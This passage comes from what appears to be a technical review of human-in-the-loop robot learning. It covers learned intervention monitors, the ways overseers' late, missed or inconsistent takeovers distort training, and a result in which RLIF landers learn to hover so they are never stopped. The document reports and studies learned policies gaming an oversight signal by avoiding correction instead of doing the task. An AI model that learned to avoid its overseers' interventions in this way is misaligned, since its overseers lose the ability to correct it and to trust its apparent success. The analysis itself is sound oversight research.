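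A monitor trained in advance can become outdated as the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* instead trains the program that allocates control while the robot is learning. At each decision point, the program leaves the policy in control, steers the arm toward a point on a successful demonstration, or runs a programmed sequence of moves, such as reopening the gripper and grasping again. It learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for giving help and for taking a long time.

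The program also withholds help for regular stretches and compares the robot's progress with that in a demonstration. It lengthens the stretches after several good ones in a row and shortens them if the robot strays too far or a safety problem occurs. Unlike an intervention rate, these stretches provide direct evidence of what the policy can do alone.

With this system, people controlled 0.77% of steps across five tasks, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. Automatic and human help together took up 56.04% of steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL, so the robot did not need less help overall. Help did decrease over time on moving a ring, the only task for which it was plotted. The policy's share of control on that task rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

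The size of these savings depends on the human baseline, which differs between the two papers. Three tasks appear under the same names in both, and the human share under HIL-SERL was higher in the second paper for all three. It was 30.2% in the first paper and 39.65% in the second for inserting a tube, 30.5% and 63.11% for wiping a whiteboard, and 49.8% and 76.57% for folding a towel. Both papers come from the same university and use the same model of arm, so the differences may reflect how readily the operators stepped in.

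Choosing the right moment may also matter less than having good help available. Replacing the learned choices in UniIntervene++ with fixed probabilities reduced success from 88% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on another. Removing the programmed moves reduced it to zero on both.

Other programs ask a person for help but ration the requests. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit $B$ on the total number of requests:

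$$\sum_t q_t \le B,$$

where $q_t$ is 1 if the robot asks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Their robot asks when its progress worsens or has been flat for a set number of steps, provided that some of the budget is left and it has not just asked. A simulated arm learned to pick up a cube every time with about half as many requests as a robot that always asked. Without help it succeeded 61% of the time. But asking at random moments also led to perfect success, with slightly fewer requests, which the researchers put down to the simplicity of the task. The helper was a program too, so it could not tire or answer late.

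In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a robot's requests for help on 20 people. Each participant supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. They completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts based on fixed rules, such as the robot standing still for 12 seconds, and one with alerts from a learned policy. The robot explored 569 square metres without alerts, 596 with the rules and 678 with the learned policy. The learned policy sent 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17 for the rules, and participants rated their workload lowest with it. They found alerts most useful when the other task had their attention. This is good evidence that alerts help busy people, but ten-minute sessions are too short to show how alerts affect people who are tired.

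### What the monitor inherits

A monitor that learns from past interventions can also learn the faults of the people who intervened. If it copied the timing of human takeovers, it would learn to wait for a setback and to treat the failures nobody caught as acceptable.

The learned alert policy picks up a subtler bias from its training data, which came from the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, extended with simulated interventions. In this data, help counts as useful if the robot explored more ground afterwards. The robot might have done so anyway, so the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help, and found that help added 7.7 square metres on average. The policy is less likely to ask for help when it predicts that help will achieve little. That makes sense if the present operator resembles the past ones, but a more skilled operator might never be asked in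 those situations.

UniIntervene learns when to intervene from progress scores rather than from the timing of human interventions. A program searches the scores for long declines, plateaus and sudden drops, and uses these as training examples. The monitor agrees well with the examples, scoring 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This shows that it has learned the program's rule, but not that the robot needed help at those moments. If a badly seated plug gets a high progress score, both the monitor and its test will be wrong, because both depend on the progress scores. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that poor progress estimates would make the monitor intervene too early or too late, and that its memory is less reliable for kinds of failure it does not contain.

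These systems also do not free the overseer from watching. The figures of 14.6% and 0.77% are the shares of steps that a person controlled, and they exclude time spent only watching. Both systems still have a person take over in unsafe situations, so someone has to notice those situations, with even less to do in between. If that person responds only to alerts, no one will catch a failure that the monitor misses.

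A second watcher helps less when it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose the operator in the invented example, who now catches 70% of failures, gets a monitor that also catches 70%. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of failures get past both. If the monitor learned from the operator's own takeovers and misses exactly the same failures, 30% still get past both.

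## How an overseer's error enters the training signal

A learning program works from a log of states, actions and rewards that marks each step a person controlled. The log does not directly show whether the overseer hesitated, fumbled or looked away. Whether an overseer's error affects the robot's behaviour depends on which parts of the log the program uses and how it uses them.

### Late takeovers

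Suppose a robot tilts the plug at step 20 and does nothing wrong after that, but the corrector takes over only at step 30. RLIF penalizes only the step just before a takeover, so the log contains a −1 at step 29 and a 0 at step 20, where the mistake occurred.

The critic then carries the penalty backward, one step per round of updates. If the tilt always leads to this takeover and no other takeover follows, the value of the action at step $t$ settles at

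$$Q(s_t,a_t)=-\gamma^{\,29-t}.$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Step 20 (the mistake) | Step 25 | Step 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.91 | −0.96 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.39 | −0.66 | −1 |

In both cases, the last action gets the lowest value even though it didn't cause the takeover. This does less harm than it might seem, because the policy only chooses between actions available in the same state. At step 29 the corrector is already reaching for the controller, so every action leads to a takeover and is worth about −1. At step 20, keeping the plug straight avoids a takeover and is worth 0, while tilting it is worth −0.91 at the higher discount factor. Once the robot has tried both, it learns to keep the plug straight and seldom reaches the position it was in at step 29.

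Further experience can therefore correct the error caused by a late penalty, and some evidence suggests that it does so when a real person supervises. In a test of RLIF, Luo and colleagues had a person supervise a real robot arm fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm reached a 100% success rate after six rounds of training over 20 minutes. Nobody measured how late the person's takeovers were, but they cannot all have been immediate.

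The repair can fail for several reasons. A penalty halves every 69 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, but every 7 steps with 0.9. The remaining difference of 0.39 at step 20 may then be too small to distinguish from errors in the critic's estimates. The robot also has to try the better action, because if its policy always tilts the plug in that position, the log contains nothing to compare the tilt with. If the gripper hides the tilt from the cameras, a straight push looks the same as a tilted one and shares its penalty, however many episodes the robot completes. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that RLIF performed worse in simulated tests when takeovers were delayed.

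Developers can penalize more of the steps before a takeover, but they have to guess how far back to go. *Res-HIL* (2026) gives the largest penalty to the last step and smaller ones to earlier steps, because it is less certain that those contributed to the takeover. In the example, the actual mistake would get the smallest penalty, or none. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the values of up to ten actions before each takeover, which would just reach the mistake at step 20 but would also include nine harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they treated all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, which suggested to them that some of those steps were good.

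Pure imitation has no critic to compensate for a late takeover. If the corrector took over at step 30, HG-DAgger would store the corrector's actions from that step onward, and no number of such recordings would include the right action for step 20. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert so that they could control the delay. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets with different delays. With the shortest delays, the humanoid earned an average reward of 4,165. With the longest, it earned 3,343, and its runs ended early about three times as often. The datasets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

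### Imitated mistakes

For every step under human control, the log records the state and the corrective action. An imitation update moves the policy's output toward that action, regardless of what happened next.

Luo and colleagues used simulated correctors to measure how the corrector's skill affects training on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. On a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert, HG-DAgger reached 73 with a corrector who scored about 90, 60 with one who scored about 40, and 29 with one who scored about 10. Imitating recorded data without corrections gave 54, so the weakest corrector seems to have lowered performance overall.

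Policies copy some flaws more closely than others. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained policies on demonstrations that contained detours. The policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk, meaning sudden changes in acceleration. This is probably because a shaky hand moves differently every time, so the shaking partly averages out, while detours tend to recur. When 80% of the demonstrations contained detours, the robot took 29% longer but could still finish the task, so a success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

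However, errors that average to zero do not always cancel out in the policy. The Maniformer team also trained a policy on data from robots whose joint readings were off by various amounts. These offsets averaged zero, but the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials. The errors came from the equipment, not the operators, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that random human errors will cancel out.

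An operator's harmless habit can become dangerous when a policy learns it. In *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of robots working near people, operators steering a waste-sorting robot at first paused when someone approached, and the trained policy often collided with that person. After the researchers told the operators to retreat instead, the policy learned to keep out of the way. In other recordings, the person always pointed at an object right after giving an instruction, and the policy began to act before the gesture. It had apparently learned to time its movements by the usual delay rather than by the pointing. Varying the delay solved this.

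A good correction can teach a policy nothing if the recording omits the reason for it. An operator who can see an object that the robot's cameras don't capture will reach for it with the correct arm, but the recording won't show why the operator chose that arm. In the Maniformer team's test of this problem, policies chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 100% when the operators first searched for the object with the robot's cameras, so that the recordings contained the evidence for the choice.

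Some systems have a way to reject poor corrections but don't use it. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a general-purpose robot policy that learns from actions labelled positive or negative. A learned value function normally assigns the labels by estimating whether an action brought the robot closer to success. For human corrections, the developers override it and label every action positive. They say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before.

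Imitation can also go wrong when every correction is good. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and half of the corrections steer 10 centimetres to the left of it and half 10 centimetres to the right. A common training method minimizes the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded ones. A policy that goes left matches half of the corrections perfectly and misses the other half by 20 centimetres, for an average squared error of 200. A policy that goes straight ahead misses all of them by 10 centimetres, for an average of only 100. Training therefore favours the collision. In general, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of the recorded actions:

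$$\arg\min_{\hat a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[a].$$

*Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes the same problem at junctions where some drivers turn left and others right. Policies that represent the whole spread of actions can keep both options, but the paper reports that a basic version could be inconsistent in city driving.

A minority of bad recordings can shift the mean in the same way. *ABC* (2022) mixed 200 recordings of a trained one-legged simulated robot with 100 recordings of random movements. Where the two kinds of recording diverged, the most common action was still the trained robot's, but the average action was not. Ordinary imitation then earned almost no reward, while a method that looks for the most common action still worked well.

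A single corrector who always goes left avoids teaching the robot to average two routes. Pooling many people's corrections helps cancel their random errors, but it also makes this averaging more likely.

### Inconsistent penalties

If operators are as inconsistent in training as they were in the replay study by Zhang and colleagues, the same action in the same state sometimes receives a penalty and sometimes doesn't.

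Suppose the robot pushes with a slight tilt under GAINS's rewards of 10 for success and −1 for a takeover. On some attempts the corrector lets it carry on and the plug goes in, for a total of 10 if discounting is left out. On others the corrector takes over and the attempt runs out of time, for a total of −1. A chart of these totals, or returns, has one peak at 10 and another at −1. If the corrector takes over with probability $p$, the average return is

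$$10(1-p)-p=10-11p.$$

With $p=0.5$ this is 4.5, a return that no attempt produces. Zhang and colleagues describe the returns as a mixture with one part for each possible sequence of future interventions, weighted by that sequence's probability. An ordinary critic stores only the mean of this mixture, which matches neither the returns of the attempts that succeeded nor those of the attempts the corrector interrupted.

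A policy that maximizes expected reward should use the mean as long as the corrector behaves consistently. But $p$ depends on the corrector as well as the robot. If the corrector becomes warier in the afternoon and $p$ rises to 0.8, the same push is worth 1.2. A policy that could also choose a slower manoeuvre worth 3 would push in the morning and switch to the manoeuvre in the afternoon, even though the plug had not changed. When the robot later works alone, its performance at pushing depends on how often the push succeeds without help, which neither mean measures.

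The average also converges slowly. With $p=0.5$, returns have a standard deviation of 5.5, so the estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 after 25 visits to the same state and 0.55 after 100. A robot in training may never visit a rare state that often.

GAINS uses a critic that estimates the whole distribution of returns. On a simulated task of pushing boxes to target positions, the estimates were widely spread early in training, and replacing this critic with an ordinary one lowered the success rate. However, returns also varied because the robot sometimes pushed a box out of the workspace, and the researchers did not separate this effect from that of human inconsistency. The result is therefore stronger evidence that keeping the spread is useful than that inconsistent people caused it.

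### Missed failures

When a corrector misses a failure, the log records the step as ordinary. RLIF gives that step a reward of 0, the highest its rule allows. A robot that scrapes the rim of the slot on every attempt while the corrector looks at a phone therefore gets the same return as a robot that works perfectly, and the reward does not train the critic to rate the perfect robot higher.

Other methods draw stronger conclusions from silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, reason that if a person chose not to intervene, the robot's actions "were already good enough". Their model of the decision is

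$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s,a_h)=\Phi\big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)]-c\big),$$

where $a_h$ is what the person would do, $a_r$ is what the person expects the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. This is more careful than treating silence as full approval. The person may have found the robot's action slightly worse but not worth the effort of correcting, or may have expected the robot to do something better than it did. But the model has no term for a person who is not watching. A program that uses it will explain a distracted person's silence by concluding that the robot was doing nearly as well as the person would have. Since $c$ is fixed in advance, growing tiredness will also look like growing satisfaction.

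When an overseer misses a failure, the policy can be trained to copy it. According to Korkmaz and Bıyık, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job* and a related method train the policy on both human actions and the robot's own uncorrected actions, with different weights for each.

Zhu and colleagues tested an older method, Expert Intervention Learning, in simulated traffic where takeovers often came late. The method treats states without an intervention as good. On a highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in every test, after covering about 130 units of distance. HG-DAgger, which does not learn from the absence of an intervention, covered about 510. The Expert Intervention Learning policy also drove the fastest. Zhu and colleagues blame the delays, because by the time of a late takeover the car has already been making mistakes without an intervention. They had stopped counting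 the 30 steps before each takeover as good, but this was not enough. On a roundabout, however, the same method completed as many trips as HG-DAgger and crashed less.

The log records what the overseer did, not what the overseer noticed, so a missed failure does not appear in it. An unmarked step looks the same whether the overseer saw the action and approved of it, saw it and waited, disliked it but was too tired to act, or never saw it. When the overseer takes over late or clumsily, the log at least contains a time and an action that a developer can examine.

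A task reward catches some of these failures. HIL-SERL's success classifier gives no reward if the plug is not in its slot at the end, whether or not the corrector was watching. But a task reward doesn't reveal a mistake in an episode that succeeds.

### Mistakes inside successful episodes

In the USB episode described at the start, the robot scraped the plug along the rim, the corrector straightened it, and the robot seated it at about step 100. With a discount factor of 0.98, credit for a success 60 steps away is discounted to 0.30. If that credit reaches the last scraping push before the takeover, the critic will rate the push as fairly good, even though it was the reason the corrector had to step in.

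Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to find such segments. They divide a rescued episode into normal robot behaviour, a poor segment, and human control. Their method, PACT, adds a small network to HIL-SERL that estimates task progress on a scale from 0 to 1. They train this network on 20 demonstrations and assume that progress at step $t$ of a $T$-step demonstration is $t/T$.

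After each successful episode with a takeover, PACT looks for a drop of more than 0.045 in estimated progress within four steps. This is roughly the progress that a 100-step demonstration makes in four or five steps. The segment that PACT treats as poor starts at the last such drop before the takeover. It ends when progress has risen for three steps in a row or, if that never happens, just before the takeover. PACT then lowers the critic's targets within the segment, most near its end.

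The segments it finds look like real mistakes, such as hesitating at a slot, grasping badly or moving in the wrong direction. Across five tasks on a real arm, the robot's direction in these segments differed from that of the nearest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. This check isn't fully independent of the method, because the same demonstrations trained the progress network. A second measure, the straight-line distance the arm covered divided by the length of its path, doesn't use the demonstrations. By that measure, the poor segments were clearly less efficient when inserting a block (0.47 against 0.58) but hardly differed when pressing a toaster handle (0.52 against 0.53).

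Liu and colleagues also checked whether the critic overestimated the value of these segments. In HIL-SERL, its estimates were higher than the returns the robot later received, by 0.02 to 0.11 on average depending on the task. Those returns included the benefit of the human rescue, so the estimates were probably even further above what the robot would have achieved alone. With PACT, the estimates were 0.04 to 0.15 lower than the returns on average. That could be an overcorrection, but some of the difference may be appropriate because the returns include help that the robot won't have when it works alone. Average success on the five tasks was 82.5% with PACT and 58% with HIL-SERL.

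PACT still depends on people in two ways. It lowers the targets only when the critic rates the robot's action above the human's at the moment of takeover, on the assumption that the human's action was better. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the human's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The progress network also counts time spent in a demonstration as progress, so if the demonstrators habitually paused before a slot, pausing there would count as getting closer to the goal.

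PACT also searches only episodes in which someone took over, so it can trace a mistake that the corrector noticed late but not one that nobody noticed. A developer could run the progress network on every episode. The network would then be a partly *independent check*, meaning a source of information about success that doesn't share the overseer's errors. It would not depend on the corrector's attention, but it would still depend on the quality of the demonstrations.

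### What more data and the logs can reveal

The four errors differ in whether collecting more data cures them and in whether a developer can find them in the logs.

| Error | Does more data cure it? | Can the developer detect it from the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Late takeover | Often, if a critic carries the penalty back and the robot tries alternatives; not under pure imitation | Partly: the logs give the time of the takeover but not of the mistake |
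| Poor corrective action | Mostly the random part; habits remain | Often: the steps carry a human mark, and detours or lost progress show up in the robot's motion |
| Inconsistent penalty | Yes for the average, if the corrector's habits stay the same | Yes, if the robot returns often enough to similar states |
| Missed failure | No | Not from the record of interventions |

More data can make missed failures a bigger problem, because each missed failure adds another example that appears acceptable. The number of takeovers doesn't reveal these misses, because it falls both when the robot improves and when the corrector misses more failures.

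The developer needs other evidence, such as a success classifier, a test without a corrector, or a second person who reviews episodes that had no takeover. Reviewing works well while failures are common. If 1% of the unmarked episodes contain a missed failure, a reviewer who watches 300 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In the earlier example, where the robot had become more reliable and its operator less alert, missed failures occurred in 0.015% of episodes. The reviewer would have to watch about 20,000 episodes for the same chance, and stay alert enough to recognize the failure.

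## When avoiding correction is not the same as doing the task

A second reviewer can catch failures that a tired overseer missed, but some failures give even a fully attentive overseer no reason to intervene. If the reward is based only on interventions, a policy that avoids them can earn a perfect score without doing its task.

### A lander that stays in the air

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a clear example from Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a small spacecraft must touch down on a landing area. The researchers recorded flights by a well-trained policy and looked for combinations of speed and position that it never reached. A program then acted as the overseer and stopped any attempt in which the lander descended too fast near the ground. They trained policies with RLIF, whose only reward is the penalty for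 an intervention, and the policies learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground.

The program applied its rule without error, and the rule was sensible, since a fast descent near the ground usually ends in a crash. But a lander that never comes down gets the same reward, 0, as one that touches down gently.

The choice then depends on a small bonus that the learning algorithm gives for varied actions to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, when this bonus is very small, RLIF first eliminates interventions and then maximizes the bonus among the policies that avoid them. Suppose the lander has four engine settings. High up, all four are safe, and choosing among them at random earns a bonus of ln 4, about 1.39, per step. Just above the ground, perhaps only one is safe, and the bonus is ln 1, or 0, so in this simplified version the bonus favours staying high.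 The real policies also varied a lot from one training run to the next, as one would expect if the reward left the choice open.

### Which policies remain

The geometry behind this result starts from a policy's *visitation frequencies*, which record how often it takes each action in each state:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same quantity without the $1-\gamma$ factor, and notes that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its visitation frequencies. It also notes that the frequencies policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, such as a triangle or a cube. The corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state.

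Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the overseer intervenes when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected intervention rate is then

$$I(d)=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

This rate is a linear function of the frequencies, so doubling how often the robot takes a penalized action doubles that action's contribution to the rate. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum on a *face*, which can be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side.

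A simple example is a lander that hovers, lands gently or drops on each attempt. Its policy is the frequencies of these choices, $h$, $l$ and $f$, which add up to 1, and its success rate is $l$. If the overseer stops only drops, the intervention rate is $f$. Any policy that never drops then has an intervention rate of zero, though its success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the overseer also stops hovering, the intervention rate is $h+f$, or $1-l$, which is zero only when the lander always lands gently.

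The polytope for a longer task has too many dimensions to draw. With ten states and four actions in each, it has 30. If the robot passes through all ten states whatever it does, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Only one of them avoids correction if the overseer stops every departure from the best action, but three quarters of them, or 786,432, avoid it if the overseer stops only one bad action in one state.

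In real tasks, avoiding an intervention can also require avoiding actions long before it. Cutting a lander's engine at a great height may not trigger an intervention immediately, but if the lander then falls too fast to slow down in time, one becomes unavoidable, so a policy that avoids all interventions must also avoid cutting the engine there. Pronovost and colleagues show that if some policy can avoid every intervention, removing all actions that trigger an intervention or make one unavoidable leaves a smaller task in which no policy triggers one. Interventions can't help the learner choose among the remaining actions.

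### How informative interventions are

*Informativeness* is how tightly the overseer's pattern of interventions pins down the behaviour that is wanted. One way to measure it is to compare the best and worst task performance among the policies with the lowest intervention rate. If $D_{\min}$ is the set of their visitation frequencies and $r^{*}$ is the true task reward, the gap is

$$\varepsilon=\max_{d,\,d'\in D_{\min}}\;\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\bigr)\,r^{*}(s,a).$$

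The smaller the gap, the more informative the interventions. In the triangle, with a reward of 1 for landing, the gap is 1 if the overseer stops only drops and 0 if the overseer also stops hovering. When the gap is small, every policy in the set comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, so it hardly matters which one training produces. Even the best one might be poor if the overseer also stops good landings.

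How informative interventions are depends on the task as well as on the overseer. If the lander only had to avoid crashing, hovering would be as good as landing, and interventions that only stopped drops would be fully informative. A developer also can't calculate the gap from the intervention log, because the formula contains the task reward, which RLIF doesn't use.

In most of their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues controlled informativeness with a threshold $B$. The simulated overseer intervened when the robot's action was worth less than the best one by more than $B$:

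$$\phi(s,a)=1\quad\text{if}\quad Q^{*}(s,\pi^{*}(s))-Q^{*}(s,a)>B,$$

and $\phi(s,a)=0$ otherwise, where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy and $Q^{*}$ gives the values of actions under it. With $B$ near zero, the overseer stops almost every departure from the best action, and with a large $B$ only serious blunders. On the lander task they used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5, and RLIF did well only when interventions were highly informative. On Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, an RLIF policy bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

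Interventions at random moments should be the least informative. If $\phi$ is the same everywhere, every policy has the same intervention rate, so $D_{\min}$ is the entire polytope. Luo and colleagues tested random interventions when they introduced RLIF. On the pen-turning task, where the reference expert scores 100, RLIF averaged 78 when the simulated overseer reacted to poor actions and 35 when it intervened at random, which was worse than imitation without corrections. With random interventions, the average also fell from 104 to 67 for a simulated walking robot and from 109 to 91 for a hopping one. The runs also started from a small set of recorded data, so interventions weren't the only influence on these scores.

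Luo and colleagues also proved a guarantee for RLIF, under assumptions that the lander's overseer does not meet. They assume an overseer who judges actions by their value for the task and usually steps in when the robot's action is worse than the overseer's own by more than $\delta$. The learned policy's shortfall from the best possible return is then at most

$$\min\{L_{\text{ref}},\,L_{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

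where $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the shortfall of the overseer's own actions, $L_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the policy the overseer judges by, and $\epsilon$ reflects how often the learned policy acts differently from them. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the last term is 0.5, out of a possible return of 100. A more lenient overseer has a larger $\delta$ and provides a weaker guarantee. The lander's overseer looks only at speed and height, so it can't tell that hovering is worth less than landing, and the guarantee does not cover it.

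When interventions leave more than one option open, no fixed rule for choosing among them is right for every task. Suppose a rule picks the action frequencies $d_f$ from these options, and let $d'$ be any other option. Some action in some state must have a different frequency in $d'$. If it is more frequent, $d'$ does better than $d_f$ on a task that rewards only that action in that state, and if it is less frequent, $d'$ does better on a task that penalizes only that action in that state. For example, photographing the surface from above requires hovering and delivering cargo requires landing, so a rule that always picks one of them fails at the other task.

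Some rules could still work well in practice for most tasks that people give to robots, but the information for choosing among rules has to come from somewhere other than the interventions. This is a simple case of a more general limit on what a learner can infer from flawed feedback.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues take that information from the *prior policy*, the one the robot had before it learned from interventions. Their method is called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

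$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right].$$

The first term penalizes interventions, as in RLIF. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the prior policy $\pi_0$, and $\omega$ sets the weight of this term. On the lander task $\omega$ was only 0.001, so avoiding interventions takes priority, and the prior policy determines the choice among the options that remain.

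Suppose the prior policy in the one-choice example lands 60% of the time, hovers 30% and drops 10%, and the overseer stops only drops. As $\omega$ approaches zero, RIFT removes the drops and keeps the other two in proportion, so the lander lands 67% of the time and hovers 33%. With RLIF's bonus for variety, it would do each 50% of the time. These experiments always used the policy's most likely action in tests, where the RIFT policy would land every time. But if the prior policy had hovered 60% of the time and landed 30%, the RIFT policy would hover every time.

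The theoretical guarantees for RIFT are weaker than its experimental results. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT improves on the prior policy only in the sense of lowering the intervention rate, which the hovering lander also achieved. They also prove that the loss of task reward is at most $2\eta+\ln|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\eta$ is the largest difference between the task reward and $\ln\pi_0$, the reward that the prior policy implicitly supplies. With four actions, the second term alone is 1.39. If the task reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the average loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative.

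The case for RIFT therefore rests on its results. The researchers trained prior policies of varying ability to imitate an expert program's demonstrations. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF on the lander, the runner and a simulated two-legged walker. Its advantage was largest when the prior policy was good and the interventions were uninformative. Some advantage is unsurprising, because RIFT uses information that RLIF lacks. RIFT also didn't need a precise $\omega$, since values within a factor of about ten of the best one worked nearly as well.

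RIFT policies landed under the same stopping rule that kept RLIF policies in the air. In another test, the researchers extended the rule so that it also stopped some descents that the expert program would have made. RIFT policies then approached the ground more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back to try again after a failed first attempt, so they were not simply repeating the prior policy. RLIF policies again stayed away from the ground.

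RIFT still failed where neither source of information covered the problem. When the overseer used a rule about horizontal motion, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground, which the rule did not penalize.

The researchers also tested a case in which RIFT should not help. They trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention penalties alone. It landed successfully in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that. This prior policy contained no information beyond what the interventions had already supplied, so staying close to it could not help the learner choose. The same could happen outside the laboratory if a company trains a policy with one overseer's interventions, then uses it as the prior policy for another round with the same overseer.

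A robot can also learn to avoid interventions without any penalty for them. An emergency stop ends the attempt, so a programmer might naturally record it as the end of the task. The critic's target for that step is then $-e$, where $e$ is 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, instead of $-e+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The estimate therefore omits all the reward the robot could have earned afterwards. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with the penalty set to zero throughout. The policy should have stayed at the level of the prior policy, but it shifted toward avoiding stops and its success rate collapsed. For this reason, RIFT keeps the value of the next state in the calculation.

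### Late, missing and needless interventions

In another test, every intervention came a fixed number of steps after the robot met the condition for it. If the attempt ended before then, the intervention came at the last step. The table gives success rates without an overseer present.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
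| 16 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The RLIF figures up to a delay of 20 steps have margins of error between 0.16 and 0.27, so the dip at 8 steps may be chance, but the collapse at 32 steps is much too large to be. On the USB bench, 32 steps would last 3.2 seconds, and RIFT's success rate did not fall even at twice that delay. This suggests that the prior policy already contained most of what the robot needed and that a badly timed penalty was enough to correct the rest.

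The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's decisions, both missed interventions (false negatives) and needless ones (false positives). Because a false positive cuts the attempt short, they measured the chance of at least one during an attempt of normal length. If a successful landing takes 300 steps, a 1% chance of a false positive at each step means a 95% chance of at least one per attempt.

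| Error rate | RLIF, needless stops (per attempt) | RIFT, needless stops (per attempt) | RLIF, missed stops (per step) | RIFT, missed stops (per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Needless stops hurt RIFT more than missed stops did, because a needless stop hides the rest of the attempt, including the landing. When 99% of attempts would contain a needless stop, RIFT did no better than RLIF, within the margins of error. Missed stops only make the average penalty smaller. If the overseer misses 99% of the steps that deserve a stop, the average penalty for such a step shrinks from 1 to 0.01, but it still applies to the right actions.

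RIFT tolerates missed stops only if they are random. An overseer with a 99% chance of missing each bad step still has a 63% chance of catching a fault that lasts 100 steps. That tolerance would not extend to a systematic error such as a blocked view, which hides the same fault every time. The delay test is closer to a systematic error because every intervention was late by the same amount, but it still assumed an overseer who eventually reacted to every fault.

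All the overseers in these experiments were programs. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulation because it let them control exactly when interventions happened, which is hard to do with people. In most of their tests, the overseer reacted to single bad actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this model of an overseer predicted real takeovers poorly. The experiments show that intervention avoidance can fail in this way and which conditions make the failure worse, but not how often it happens with human overseers.

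### Human overseers and task rewards

The closest evidence from people comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained RLIF on a simulated cabinet-opening task. Human operators decided when to intervene, and a trained program supplied the corrective actions. For about 3,000 steps, RLIF with interventions alone did as well as a version that also received success rewards and safety penalties, but then the interventions-only version's performance dropped rapidly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the policy had mainly learned to avoid interventions and had nothing to guide it toward opening the cabinet. The lander showed the same pattern. However, the cabinet experiment covers only one task and doesn't separate the effect of the success reward from that of the safety penalties.

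RLIF also failed in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, where four people supervised it and training was limited to 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on another. This failure is weaker evidence about intervention avoidance, because HIL-SERL failed within the same limits even though it had a task reward. However, RLIF succeeded with a human supervisor in the peg test, and Luo and colleagues report a 95% success rate on a second real task, unfolding a cloth.

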